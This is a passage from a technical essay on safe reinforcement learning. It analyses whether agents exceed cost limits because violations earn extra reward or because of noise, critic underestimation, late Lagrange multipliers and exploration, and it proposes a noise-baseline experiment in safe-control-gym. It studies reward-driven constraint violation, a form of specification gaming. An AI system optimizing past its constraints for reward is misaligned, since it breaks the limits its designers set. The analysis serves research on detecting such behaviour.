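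The $t$ values assume that the printed spread is across seeds, but the paper is ambiguous. The table's caption mentions averages over ten seeds "with standard deviations", while a figure caption for the same results describes standard deviations over the last 5% of training. A spread over time would not give the standard error across seeds, and the $t$ values would be meaningless. A spread across seeds is more likely, because the text discusses the table's large variance "even across 10 seeds". Also, if the HalfCheetah spread of 428 were variation over time, the average of ten runs would have to swing between almost no speeding and almost constant speeding near the end of training. The PID result at a limit of 25 would still pass the corrected test unless the true spread were more than twice the printed one.

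On the same reading, the PID rule violated the constraint on practically every seed. No value in a set of ten can be more than three standard deviations from the mean, so the lowest of the ten costs was at least $30.84 - 3 \times 1.98 = 24.9$.

The cause is less clear. The PID runs had a higher return than the gradient runs (24.7 against 22.8), as expected if violating the limit increased reward. But their cost was almost as high with a limit of 10, so it barely responded to the limit. Spoor and colleagues tested only one configuration of the PID rule, and its multiplier may have adjusted too slowly in every run. Running another hundred seeds would give a more precise estimate of the excess but wouldn't show which explanation is right.

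### Splitting the excess cost

Recurrence is a matter of degree, and a simple model can measure it. Let $C_{s,e}$ be the cost of episode $e$ for the policy trained with seed $s$, and write

$$C_{s,e} = d + b + a_s + \varepsilon_{s,e}.$$

Here $b$ is the average excess over all possible seeds, $a_s$ is how far the policy from seed $s$ differs from that average, and $\varepsilon_{s,e}$ is the variation between its episodes. If $a_s$ has variance $\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2$ and $\varepsilon_{s,e}$ has variance $\sigma_{\text{ep}}^2$, the average over $S$ seeds with $E$ episodes each has variance

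$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2}{S} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{ep}}^2}{S E}.$$

Adding episodes per seed shrinks only the second term, but adding seeds shrinks both. For the earlier policy whose episodes have a cost of either 10 or 150, $\sigma_{\text{ep}} = 42$. If $\sigma_{\text{seed}} = 3$, ten seeds with 128 episodes each give a standard error of 1.5. Doubling the episodes reduces it to 1.3, and doubling the seeds instead reduces it to 1.1. Even with unlimited episodes, ten seeds would leave a standard error of 0.95.

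To estimate the two variances, we calculate the variance of the seed averages and subtract the part that variation between episodes alone would produce. If the seed averages have a variance of 25, variation between episodes accounts for $42^2/128 \approx 14$ of it, and differences between the trained policies account for the other 11.

An incentive that affects every run appears in $b$, along with any systematic flaw in the method. But an incentive can also appear in $a_s$, if training reaches the higher-return violation on only some seeds. This probably happened on HalfCheetah with a constant multiplier and a limit of 400, where about three of the ten runs seem to have been speeding almost constantly. The published means and standard deviations of cost and return fit almost exactly if those three runs had a cost of about 900 and a return of about 6,950, while the other seven had a cost of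 about 20 and a return of about 2,860. The violating runs would then have more than twice the return of the others. A violation that recurs on only a minority of seeds may therefore still be optimized.

If a researcher tests every seed on the same layouts and those happen to be hard, cost will rise for all seeds and the increase can be mistaken for part of $b$. Reveron-Fonseca's analysis therefore includes a separate term for the map. For the memoryless network, the variance between maps was 28 times the variance between seeds. With 64 test maps, adding seeds could never have brought the estimate of its success rate on new maps to within 5 percentage points.

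Turning a measurement into a yes-or-no verdict adds a lot of noise. Reveron-Fonseca also recorded whether each run had "acquired" the task, which required two consecutive test results above a threshold. Replaying the saved networks with new random actions changed the verdict for 8 of the 30 runs with memory, and test noise accounted for 76% of the variance in the verdicts. Detecting a 10-point difference would take 93 seeds using the verdict but 11 using the success rate. "Violated" and "complied" are also yes-or-no verdicts, and they should be especially unstable when training pushes costs towards the threshold.

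The variance components differ in size between settings. In *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026), the training seed explained at most 10% of the variance and repeated testing explained none. Most of the variance came from the choice of training data and remaining differences between runs.

### The same arithmetic for language models

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use a similar split to ask whether language models fail systematically or inconsistently. They divide a model's expected error on a question into

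$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance},$$

where bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance is the scatter of its answers around their average. The share of error that comes from variance is the "error-incoherence". A model that always gives the same wrong answer has an incoherence of 0, and a model whose answers are right on average but scattered has an incoherence of 1.

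The study took at least 30 samples per question from models released in 2025, on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and safety questionnaires. Errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions, even across the same model's attempts at a single question. Larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest questions incoherence stayed the same or rose with model size, with a noisy trend. Averaging several answers reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers but left the bias unchanged, just as running more episodes reduces the noise in a measured cost but not the true excess over the limit.

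Hägele and colleagues sampled repeatedly from a fixed model, whereas an experiment with seeds retrains the model for each seed. Their variance therefore corresponds to $\varepsilon_{s,e}$, while their bias combines $b$ and $a_s$. If one trained model consistently gives a wrong answer, that doesn't show that another training run would produce the same mistake.

Hägele and colleagues compare errors dominated by variance to industrial accidents, and errors dominated by bias to the pursuit of a wrong goal. The comparison can fail for constrained policies. In the two-route example, the best policy's episodes have a cost of 40 or 10 equally often. Measured against a target of 25, its bias is 0 and its variance is 225, so its incoherence is 1. Yet training keeps every trip along the fast route because it earns extra return, so random behaviour can itself result from optimization.

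The study also provides little evidence about errors caused by a badly chosen reward. Hägele and colleagues split bias into a gap between the model's behaviour and its training objective, and a gap between that objective and what the designers intended. They believe the second gap was negligible in their tasks, but worry that it would dominate where the objective is poorly specified.

### How many seeds are enough

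Tomilin and colleagues trained every method in CRAX with 20 seeds on the easiest level of all eight tasks to measure how quickly results stabilize as seeds are added. The half-width of the 95% confidence interval for final reward and cost averaged about 90% of the mean with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. For a measured cost of 25, that would mean margins of about 22, 10 and 5.5.

With ten seeds, the half-width was about 5% on Point Goal and Point Circle but about 30% on Point Push, Spider Lift and Walker Pathway. It stayed at about 30% on the hardest tasks even with 20 seeds, because the robot occasionally failed to learn anything useful. An average cost of 26 would be hard to distinguish from 25 on any of these tasks.

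Using few seeds can also make a result look more certain than it is. On Reacher Reach and Point Push, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to agree. If results are normally distributed, the standard deviation across three seeds is less than half the true value about 22% of the time, compared with about 1% for ten seeds.

*How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) explains how the number of seeds affects the chances of finding a false difference and of missing a real one. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), by the same three researchers, compares the rates of both errors across statistical tests, including when the results are not normally distributed.

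Agarwal and colleagues found that three to ten runs were still the norm in 2021. They trained five methods 100 times each on 26 Atari games and repeatedly drew smaller samples from the results. Reliable median scores took 50 to 100 runs, more than most research groups could carry out. They recommended reporting intervals instead of single numbers and not dividing results strictly into significant and insignificant. They also warned that bootstrap intervals, which resample the observed runs, are too narrow with only three runs.

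Another of their recommendations, the interquartile mean, suits reward better than cost. It averages only the middle half of the runs, so a few unusual runs can't dominate the result. But if two seeds out of ten produce a dangerous policy, this average leaves them out, so for safety it's better to show the cost of every seed.

The number of seeds needed depends on the size of the effect. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a paper on further training of already trained models, calculates that confirming a 5-point gain takes 16 seeds per version when results have a standard deviation of 5 points. A 2-point gain takes about 99, because halving the effect quadruples the number of seeds. Testing one method's cost against a limit takes half as many seeds as each version needs in such a comparison, because the limit is known exactly. Even so, with the constant multiplier's spread of 1.82 on the Goal task,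 an 80% chance of detecting a true excess of 0.48 would take about 113 seeds. Reliably identifying the best of several methods can require hundreds or thousands of seeds per task, according to *Position* (2024), a paper on the limits of benchmarking.

*When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) recommends comparing two versions of a method by training both with the same seeds and analysing the differences. This reduces noise if seeds that raise one version's result tend to raise the other's too.

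Papers differ in how they handle variation across training runs. *SoK* (2026) reviewed 66 papers that apply deep reinforcement learning to cybersecurity and found that 38 did not discuss repeated runs or their variance. Only 22 repeated the training and analysed the variance. In safe reinforcement learning, *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses ten seeds and 99% confidence intervals based on a normal distribution. With so few seeds, these intervals are slightly too narrow and contain the true value about 97% of the time.

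*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) treats each training seed, rather than each test question, as an independent observation. Violations should be counted the same way. Testing ten seeds for 128 episodes each gives 1,280 measured costs, but only ten independent chances for training to produce a policy that exceeds the limit.

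## Which learning errors look like optimized violation?

A method can exceed its cost limit $d$ on every seed, and gain reward by doing so, because of an error in how it learns. It may underestimate the cost of its actions, or its multiplier may adjust too late. Either error makes the constraint weaker than the designer intended, so training for reward can lead the policy to exceed the limit. In a table of final results, such violations look much like violations caused by an incentive, but each error has effects that researchers can measure during training.

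### Choosing by estimated cost

Many methods rely on a cost critic, a network that predicts the future cost of each action. When cost is too high, training steers the policy towards actions with low predicted cost. Even if the critic's errors average zero over all actions, the policy therefore tends to choose actions whose cost the critic underestimates.

Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 10, and the critic independently estimates each at 8 or 12 with equal probability. Each estimate is right on average. But the lower of the two is 8 unless both happen to be 12, so it averages

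$$\tfrac{3}{4}\times 8+\tfrac{1}{4}\times 12=9.$$

If a policy chooses between two actions that each have a true cost of 10, and each cost estimate is independently 2 too high or 2 too low with equal probability, the lower estimate averages 9. The chosen action's cost is therefore underestimated by 10% on average. With ten such actions, the lowest estimate averages 8.004. Reward plays no part in this underestimate. If one of the two actions had a true cost of 11, with the same errors, the policy would pick it a quarter of the time and gain nothing from it.

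The bias can grow because the critic learns partly from its own predictions. Its training target for an action is the immediate cost plus the discounted prediction for the next step. If every target is too low by $b$, the total error $B$ satisfies $B=b+\gamma B$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, so

$$B=\frac{b}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, a critic that underestimates cost by 0.01 per step underestimates the discounted total by 1. A policy with a steady 25 unsafe steps per 1,000 has a discounted cost of about 2.5, so the critic would miss 40% of it.

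Wu, Tang and colleagues point out in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that cost estimates have to be more accurate than reward estimates. Adding 3 to every reward estimate doesn't change which action looks best, but subtracting 3 from every cost estimate can make a policy that exceeds the cost limit appear to obey it. The multiplier then falls when it should rise.

They measured the bias in SAC-Lagrangian. Much of the stored experience it learns from comes from earlier policies, which makes the critic's estimates for the current policy less accurate. During training, Wu and colleagues ran the current policy for 100 episodes at a time and compared its average discounted cost with the critic's estimate. On both tasks they plotted, the estimate was far too low and the policy satisfied the constraint poorly. (SAC-Lagrangian doesn't always err in this direction. In CRAX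 it finished well below the limit.)

The correction is to train several critics on the same data from different starting weights, then estimate an action's cost as the mean of their estimates plus $k$ standard deviations. If two critics estimate the cost at 8 and 12, then $k=0.5$ gives 11. Setting $k=0$ led to significantly more violations, and on two button-pressing tasks the method never converged to a policy that met the limit.

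This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because raising every cost estimate has much the same effect as lowering the limit and would also reduce violations that came from an incentive. The full method's behavior during training is stronger evidence. As its critics came to agree, the inflated estimate approached the true cost, and the cost of training episodes moved closer to the limit. The method could apparently meet the limit without a permanent safety margin once its estimates were accurate.

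Underestimating cost causes lasting violations mainly when the multiplier update also uses that estimate, as in Wu and colleagues' formulation. PPO-Lagrangian usually updates its multiplier from the measured cost of whole episodes. If its critic underestimates all costs by 20%, $\lambda$ can rise by 25% to compensate, and the average cost should still end up at the limit.

### Corrections that target risky states

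Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, found the same bias in two methods that learn only from fresh experience, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) and the PID version of the Lagrangian method. The critics' estimates were consistently lower than the true cost, which was measured over 1,000 episodes. Gao and colleagues attribute the violations during training to this underestimation. For the PID method, that explanation seems more plausible for temporary violations than for lasting ones, because the method's multiplier normally responds to measured cost.

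Gao and colleagues' method, MICE, stores unsafe states that the robot recently visited and adds cost to states that resemble them. The extra cost shrinks when the estimate gets too high. MICE brought the estimates close to the true values and reduced violations. To test whether any increase in the estimates would have the same effect, they replaced the memory with fixed additions of 3, 5 or 15. Violations were more frequent with 5 than with 3, so greater pessimism alone doesn't explain the improvement.

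Gao and colleagues also tried training two critics and using the higher estimate, which reduced the bias but didn't remove it. They attribute the remaining bias to a correlation between the two networks. In the two-action example, the lower of the two actions' estimates would average 10.25, slightly above the true cost, if the critics' errors were independent, but it would stay at 9 if the critics always made the same errors.

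In three of their comparisons, the uncorrected method violated the limit and had a higher return than the corrected one. The method was CPO on a task where a car drives to goals among hazards, and PID Lagrangian on the HalfCheetah and Ant running tasks. Correcting a cost estimate can therefore remove both a violation and the extra reward that came with it, as removing an incentive to violate the limit would.

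### Violations while the method explores

Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, studied navigation tasks with a limit of 10 per 400-step episode. Their critics predict discounted cost, so they convert the limit with

$$d_{\text{critic}}=d_{\text{episode}}\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T}}{T(1-\gamma)}.$$

For $T=400$ and $\gamma=0.975$, this gives a limit of 1.0. If the critic's estimate is too low by 0.1, the policy can incur about one extra unit of cost per episode without appearing to exceed the limit.

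Early in training the critics underestimated cost, and the policies violated the constraint in both training and test episodes. Li and colleagues conclude that underestimation is the main bottleneck when costs are rare.

They also counted how often reward and cost conflicted, meaning that shifting an action in the method's chosen direction would lower the estimated reward or raise the estimated cost. During the first 200,000 steps this happened less than 10% of the time, and less than 2% on a box-pushing task. I would expect more conflicts if an incentive had caused the early violations. But the count relies on the same inaccurate critics, and the signals are so rare that most of the gradients are close to zero, so I think this evidence is suggestive at most.

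Exploration can cause violations too. Some methods look for better behaviour by trying actions whose reward is uncertain but might be high. ORAC does this without enforcing the cost limit during data collection. COX-Q makes smaller exploratory changes when the predicted cost would exceed the limit. Li and colleagues, who developed COX-Q, compared both methods with three others in simulated driving. The table shows total collisions and departures from the road across three traffic scenarios, with one training run per scenario and 6,000 test episodes per method.

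| Method | Events during training | Events in test episodes |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with PID multiplier | 14,179 | 918 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 5,290 | 288 |
| CAL (Wu and colleagues' method) | 3,958 | 253 |
| ORAC | 10,641 | 152 |
| COX-Q | 4,582 | 138 |

Violations during training are a poor guide to what the finished policy will do. ORAC had more than twice as many events as COX-Q during training but only slightly more in the tests. The gap narrowed partly because 985 of ORAC's test episodes ran out of time, against 5 for COX-Q, and a car that waits too long rarely crashes.

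Li and colleagues also found violations caused by a real incentive. When they penalized leaving the road less than colliding, the car drove off the road to incur the smaller penalty and didn't learn to avoid collisions. Someone who saw only the trajectories might have blamed poor steering.

### A multiplier that reacts late

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, describe how a late multiplier makes a policy alternate between violation and excessive caution. A simple model shows the timing. Let $C$ be the policy's average cost and $\lambda^*$ the multiplier at which cost would stay constant. Near that point, the gradient rule and the policy's response are roughly

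$$\frac{d\lambda}{dt}=\eta\,(C-d),\qquad \frac{dC}{dt}=-\kappa\,(\lambda-\lambda^*),$$

where $\kappa$ measures how strongly the policy responds to the multiplier. Combining them gives

$$\frac{d^2C}{dt^2}=-\eta\kappa\,(C-d).$$

This is the equation of a frictionless spring, so cost keeps oscillating around the limit $d$. The multiplier peaks a quarter of a cycle after cost does, just as cost falls back through $d$.

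Suppose the cost oscillates sinusoidally between 15 and 35, and the limit is 25. The long-run average cost is 25, so the method appears to comply, but half of the policies during training exceed the limit. A score that counts only the excess above 25 averages $10/\pi\approx 3.2$.

The swings cancel out in the average, but the violations during the multiplier's initial climb don't. Under the gradient rule, $\lambda$ reaches $\lambda^*$ from 0 only after the excess costs of successive policies add up to at least $\lambda^*/\eta$. This is why the first nine policies in the two-route example exceeded the limit. All nine took the fast route because it earns more reward, so their violations are optimized, although they would have ended sooner if $\lambda$ had risen faster.

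### How long violations last

Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, propose two measures that final averages leave out. Violation frequency is the share of training epochs with an average cost above the limit, ignoring the first 30% of training. Recovery time is the number of epochs from the start of a violation until the policy is safe again. (An epoch here is 20,000 steps, and a run has 500 of them.)

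Their method adds a second penalty that takes effect as soon as cost exceeds the limit, so the effective multiplier is

$$\lambda_{\text{eff}}=\lambda+\alpha\,\frac{(C-d)_+}{\lVert\nabla C\rVert^2}.$$

The gradient $\nabla C$ measures how sensitive cost is to changes in the policy's parameters. Dividing by its square makes the correction smaller where a slight change could overshoot. The constant $\alpha$ scales the whole correction.

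The table compares CSPO with PPO-Lagrangian over five seeds. The last column is PPO-Lagrangian's return after recovery divided by its return before. The violation counts must be counts of epochs, because that many separate violations of the reported length wouldn't fit into a run.

| Task | Violations, PPO-Lagrangian → CSPO | Recovery in epochs, PPO-Lagrangian → CSPO | Return after / before |
|---|---|---|---|
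| PointGoal | 112 → 66 | 7.1 → 3.1 | 1.00 |
| PointButton | 83 → 104 | 5.1 → 3.7 | 0.98 |
| CarButton | 214 → 116 | 11.8 → 4.5 | 0.85 |
| Ant | 122 → 123 | 14.0 → 5.2 | 1.00 |
| HalfCheetah | 110 → 40 | 26.3 → 8.2 | 1.01 |
| Hopper | 83 → 13 | 20.7 → 2.3 | 0.82 |

On Ant, the two methods spent equally long above the limit, but dividing violations by recovery time suggests about nine long violations per run for PPO-Lagrangian and 24 short ones for CSPO. If violations had occurred at the same overall frequency but independently in each epoch of the measured period, a typical one would have lasted only about 1.5 epochs. Long violations therefore suggest a slow multiplier, while noise near the limit would produce very short ones.

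Belouadah and colleagues use the return ratio to check that recovery doesn't ruin performance, but it also indicates whether the violations raised return. On PointGoal, Ant and HalfCheetah, PPO-Lagrangian's return barely changed when it became safe again, so its violations probably added little. The drops on CarButton and Hopper are larger but vary a lot between seeds. Return also tends to grow during training, which could hide a small drop.

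### Faster control of the multiplier

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses active disturbance rejection control, a technique from control engineering. The method estimates how much cost is drifting for reasons the controller doesn't model, such as changes in the policy, and adjusts the multiplier to cancel the drift. The method also lowers the target gradually from the initial cost to $d$, so that the multiplier doesn't change too sharply at the start.

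The experiment tested three multiplier rules with four learning methods on CarPush, a task in which a car pushes a box past hazards. Each table cell gives the share of training spent violating the constraint and the average cost.

| Learning method | Plain multiplier | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 68%, 43.4 | 62%, 33.7 | 42%, 29.2 |
| TRPO | 55%, 31.0 | 45%, 25.8 | 29%, 20.5 |
| DDPG | 66%, 35.0 | 52%, 28.4 | 47%, 21.6 |
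| TD3 | 81%, 43.4 | 70%, 38.9 | 41%, 20.7 |

The violation rate fell at each step for all four learning methods. On a second task, the order was the same, except that PID was slightly worse than the plain rule with DDPG. Reward stayed competitive, so a slow multiplier probably caused many of the violations.

But smaller swings account for only part of the improvement. If the limit was the usual 25, three of the four average costs with ADRC are well below it, and a lower average cost reduces violations even if the swings stay the same size. The violation rate also depends heavily on ADRC's settings. On the second task, changing one ADRC constant from 1 to 0.01 reduced PPO's violation rate from 70% to 20%.

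The clearest case is TRPO's final performance on a swimming task. Replacing PID with ADRC reduced violations from 38% to 12% while reward rose from 28.7 to 36.3. Individual violations may have increased reward, but the method did better overall with fewer of them.

### Why Safety Gym's errors fell on the rewarding side

In Safety Gym's 2019 baselines, return and excess cost varied widely with the choice of method. On average over the 18 environments, CPO kept 0.784 of unconstrained PPO's return and 0.593 of its excess cost, while PPO-Lagrangian kept 0.24 of the return and 0.026 of the excess cost. Ray and colleagues attributed CPO's violations to approximation error.

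CPO has no slowly changing multiplier. At each update it predicts how small changes to the policy would affect return and cost, then picks the change with the highest predicted return among those predicted to meet the limit. The prediction is only approximate. The standard guarantee, which Gao and colleagues tighten for their own method, allows the discounted cost to exceed the limit by up to

$$\frac{\sqrt{2\varphi}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

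Here $\varphi$ limits the size of the update, and $\epsilon$ is the largest change in any state's expected future cost from following the new policy instead of the old one for one step. With common settings of $\varphi=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the bound is about $1{,}400\,\epsilon$. Even with $\epsilon=0.01$, the bound allows an excess of 14, while a steady rate of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000 has a total discounted cost of 2.5.

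This explains how CPO could violate the limit but not why it earned so much return while doing so. An approximation error is not biased toward higher reward, so one might expect it to produce policies that violate the limit and also earn little return.

Reward probably determines what the policy does where a constraint is weakly enforced. In the two-route example, suppose the method's cost estimate is always a fraction $k$ of the true cost. Training then settles where the *estimated* cost is 25, so the true cost is $25/k$, as long as this is between 10 and 40.

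| $k$ | True cost | Return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 31.25 | 8.83 |
| 1 | 25 | 8 |
| 1.25 | 20 | 7.33 |

Underestimating a policy's constraint violations leads to actual violations and extra return, while overestimating them leads to a safe policy with less return. Even if the two errors are equally common, training runs with higher return will have more violations.

The violations at $k=0.8$ count as optimized because they would disappear if the fast route had a lower return than the slow one, even though correcting the estimate would also remove them. By contrast, when two actions earn equal reward and a critic's random error makes the one with the higher constraint cost appear to have the lower constraint cost, changing how much reward violations generally earn would not fix the mistake.

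The Safety Gym averages fit this account reasonably well. Going from PPO to CPO loses about 0.53 units of return per unit of excess cost removed, and going from CPO to PPO-Lagrangian loses about 0.96. Because the return–cost frontier is concave, each further reduction in cost should lose more return. CPO's result looks roughly like what a looser limit would produce, although averages over 18 environments can't rule out differences in skill.

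More recent results for CPO are much closer to the limit. In Belouadah and colleagues' comparison, its average costs on four navigation tasks were 25.0, 26.9, 27.4 and 33.3, with a limit of 25. On three of the tasks, including two where CPO exceeded the limit, CSPO had a higher return and a lower cost than CPO. So CPO's remaining violations there aren't evidence that a high return required exceeding the limit.

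### The trace of each error

Researchers can check for all of these errors by recording the estimated cost, the measured cost and the multiplier throughout training. Even when these records reveal an error, reward may also have contributed to the violations, as it does when $k=0.8$.

| Source of violations | Estimated cost compared with true cost | Link to the multiplier | Further sign |
|---|---|---|---|
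| Underestimated cost | Below | Multiplier stays too low if it relies on the estimate | Gap appears when fresh episodes measure the true cost |
| Late multiplier | Can be accurate | Violations end around the time the multiplier peaks | Long runs of violations alternate with excessive caution |
| Inaccurate policy update, as in CPO | Can be accurate before the update | None | Measured cost after an update exceeds the predicted cost |
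| Risky exploration | Can be accurate | None | Training episodes violate the limit more than test episodes |
| Noise, or an incentive without these errors | Accurate | None | Neither trace appears, so telling them apart requires an experiment |

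## What experiment would separate optimization from noise?

A controller trained to stay inside a boundary will still cross it sometimes, because gusts of wind and random actions push it off course. A good experiment first measures how many violations these accidents cause on their own, then changes the reward for crossing, retrains the controller, and checks whether violations rise above that baseline.

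Suppose a drone flies alongside a forbidden zone and aims to stay a distance $m$ from its edge. Disturbances scatter its position around the aim in a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The probability that the drone is over the line at a given step is

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{crossing}) = \Phi(-m/\sigma),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives 2.3% for a margin of $2\sigma$, 16% for a margin of $\sigma$ and 50% for no margin.

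Noise carries the drone over the line in all three cases, but training may have set the margin, which is the distance from the line at which the drone aims to fly. A drone with a margin of $\sigma$ crosses about seven times as often as one with a margin of $2\sigma$, and it may fly that close because doing so earns more reward. So the experiment has to measure how the margin changes with the reward.

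### How reward sets the margin

Suppose that flying one unit closer to the edge earns $b$ more reward per step, and that training subtracts a penalty $p$ for every unsafe step. Apart from a constant, the expected reward per step is $-bm - p\,\Phi(-m/\sigma)$. It is highest near the edge when

$$\varphi(m/\sigma) = \frac{b\sigma}{p},$$

where $\varphi$ is the height of the normal curve.

| $b\sigma/p$ | Best margin | Crossings |
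|---|---|---|
| 0.054 | $2\sigma$ | 2.3% |
| 0.242 | $\sigma$ | 16% |
| 0.399 | 0 | 50% |

Making closeness 4.5 times as rewarding therefore halves the margin. As $b$ shrinks to zero, the best margin keeps growing and crossings disappear. (If reward keeps rising far beyond the edge, the drone may do better to ignore the penalty and stay there.)

Testing a policy under stronger noise, both before and after retraining, would also show whether training sets the margin. If $\sigma$ doubles and the drone keeps its margin at twice the old $\sigma$, crossings rise from 2.3% to 16% of steps. If it retrains under the new noise with the same $b$ and $p$, it widens its margin by about 60% and crosses on only 5.3% of steps. *Think Fast, Plan Selectively* (2026) injects five types of disturbance after training, so its controllers cannot adjust this way.

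With a cost limit, $p$ is the Lagrange multiplier. A limit of 25 unsafe steps in 1,000 allows a crossing rate of 2.5%, which corresponds to a margin of $1.96\sigma$ for any positive $b$. Because the multiplier can cancel a partial change in $b$, an experiment on a constrained method should entirely remove the reward for crossing.

### Building the baseline in safe-control-gym

safe-control-gym suits this experiment because the experimenter can control the noise and knows the physics. As Yuan and colleagues describe, it can add white noise, steps or impulses to a controller's actions and observations, push the robot with external forces, and randomize its starting state or mass. A configuration file lets another researcher repeat the same conditions. The software also supplies the equations of motion, from which one can calculate $\sigma$ for a simple controller.

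It includes classical controllers that do not learn from reward, such as the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), which computes its corrections from a linear approximation of the equations of motion. An experimenter could set an LQR to hold a position $2\sigma$ inside the edge, switch on the disturbances and count the crossings. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does something similar, adding normally distributed noise to an LQR and measuring the share of unsafe steps over 100 episodes per setting. But it varies the noise's mean, which pushes the controller steadily in one direction. A noise baseline should vary the spread instead.

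The disturbance must also be independent of the constraint boundary. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains robots against an adversary that tries to make them violate constraints or stop making progress. Such an adversary is useful for testing robustness, but using it here would greatly overstate the effect of ordinary noise.

Classical controllers can also operate at the constraint boundary. Model predictive control (MPC) plans a short sequence of actions that minimizes tracking error within the constraints, carries out the first action, and plans again. If the path it is meant to follow lies beyond the boundary, its best plan runs along the boundary. With $m = 0$, a tiny disturbance would then push it over about half the time. These crossings come from optimizing an objective, even though the controller learned nothing from reward. Robust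 versions of MPC avoid them by tightening the constraints enough to absorb the largest expected disturbance.

Even simpler controllers may have been optimized. *Robotic Control Optimization Through Kernel Selection in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), for example, tunes the settings of a classical drone controller in safe-control-gym to improve tracking. For a noise baseline, the experimenter should set the margin by hand and keep it fixed.

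### Published experiments on violations and disturbances

The first safe-control-gym results show a violation caused by a wrong model. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) gave an MPC controller a drone model with 150% of the true mass and moment of inertia. The model underestimated how much full thrust would move the drone, which quickly broke its position limit. A second version of the controller corrected the model with 800 data points, about 80 seconds of flight, and stayed within the limit, keeping a margin proportional to the 95% confidence interval of its predictions. Both controllers had the same task, so the difference in violations came from their models of the physics.

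Brunke and colleagues also trained PPO on the cart-pole with ten seeds. Two versions that took the constraint into account performed as well as plain PPO with far fewer violations, so the extra violations probably did little to improve performance. However, each episode ended at the first violation, and this rule can itself encourage or discourage violations, depending on the reward. Ending early loses future reward if the robot gets 1 for every step it stays upright, but avoids further losses if every step brings a negative reward for tracking error. safe-control-gym offers both kinds of reward.

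In Yuan and colleagues' robustness tests on the same task, a controller trained against adversarial pushes coped well with random noise on its actions but less well with a change in the pole's length. One type of disturbance therefore can't substitute for another, so the baseline needs the same type as the experiment.

*Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) comes closer to varying the incentive. Its simulated drone had five seconds to fly a figure-eight that extended 2 m to either side. The position limits were 5% tighter than the path, and the speed limit was 2 m/s. If the sideways motion follows a sine wave, a drone that tracked the path perfectly would break the position limit on 20% of steps and the speed limit on another 41%, so the tracking reward favours many violations.

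They trained PPO with five seeds at each of four penalties per unsafe step. The maximum return was 250.

| Penalty | Unsafe steps during training | Return of the finished policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.8% | 222 |
| 0.01 | 78.0% | 229 |
| 0.1 | 67.0% | 222 |
| 1 | 74.5% | 207 |

A drone can earn at most 1 reward per step, so with a penalty of 1, no unsafe step brings a net gain by itself. Yet about three quarters of training steps were unsafe. Many of those violations probably came from exploration or lack of skill. The finished policies responded more to the penalty, with fewer violations as it rose.

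Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also trained controllers for a real drone in a simulator with randomized physics and added noise. Raising the penalty from 0 to 1 cut unsafe training steps from 47.7% to 14.3%. This effect was much larger than in the first experiment, but the path, the limits and the simulator changed along with the noise, so the noise may not explain the difference.

*Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) compares an LQR with learned controllers in safe-control-gym. The learned controllers used SAC with three seeds each, and the LQR was run once. Each cell shows the share of unsafe steps and the return.

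| Task | LQR | SAC | SAC with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, hold still | 16.4%, 5.5 | 23.0%, 88.5 | 21.8%, 54.4 |
| Cart-pole, follow path | 46.3%, 30.4 | 35.0%, 95.6 | 18.3%, 89.3 |
| Drone, hold still | 64.0%, 72.4 | 0.6%, 196.0 | 0.3%, 195.3 |
| Drone, follow path | 69.8%, 84.5 | 12.5%, 195.8 | 0.7%, 192.7 |

The LQR's low returns suggest that its violations mostly reflect poor control, so they are not a measure of noise. If they were, SAC would have fewer violations than noise alone on three of the four tasks, which makes no sense. A classical controller is a useful baseline only if it does the task about as well as the learned one. *Learning Structured Locomotion References for Optimization-Based Whole-Body Control* (2026) makes a similar point about walking robots. Its learned system survived 77% of disturbance tests and an MPC system survived 50%, but the paper warns that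 comparing complete systems does not isolate the cause.

The penalty column is more informative. On the drone's path-following task, the penalty removed 94% of SAC's violations and reduced its return by 1.6%, so most of those violations added almost nothing to the return.

Kushwaha and Biron also report zero violations on both cart-pole tasks for their own method, which corrects unsafe actions before the robot carries them out. Their figures conflict, which weakens what would otherwise be strong evidence that SAC's violations were unnecessary. When holding still, the method has the same cost as plain SAC, 9.6. Its smallest distance to the boundary is 1.94, but a cart confined to 0.2 m on either side of the centre cannot be more than 0.2 m from the nearest edge. The zero violations may have been counted against a wider boundary.

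### How long each violation lasts

The timing of unsafe steps also helps separate optimization from noise. If each step is unsafe with probability 2.3%, independently of the others, a run of unsafe steps lasts 1.02 steps on average. A robot that deliberately cuts through a hazard stays unsafe until it reaches the other side, perhaps a dozen steps later.

But physics also produces long runs, because a drone that drifts over a line needs time to come back. Suppose its deviation from the intended path follows

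$$x_{k+1} = a\,x_k + w_k,$$

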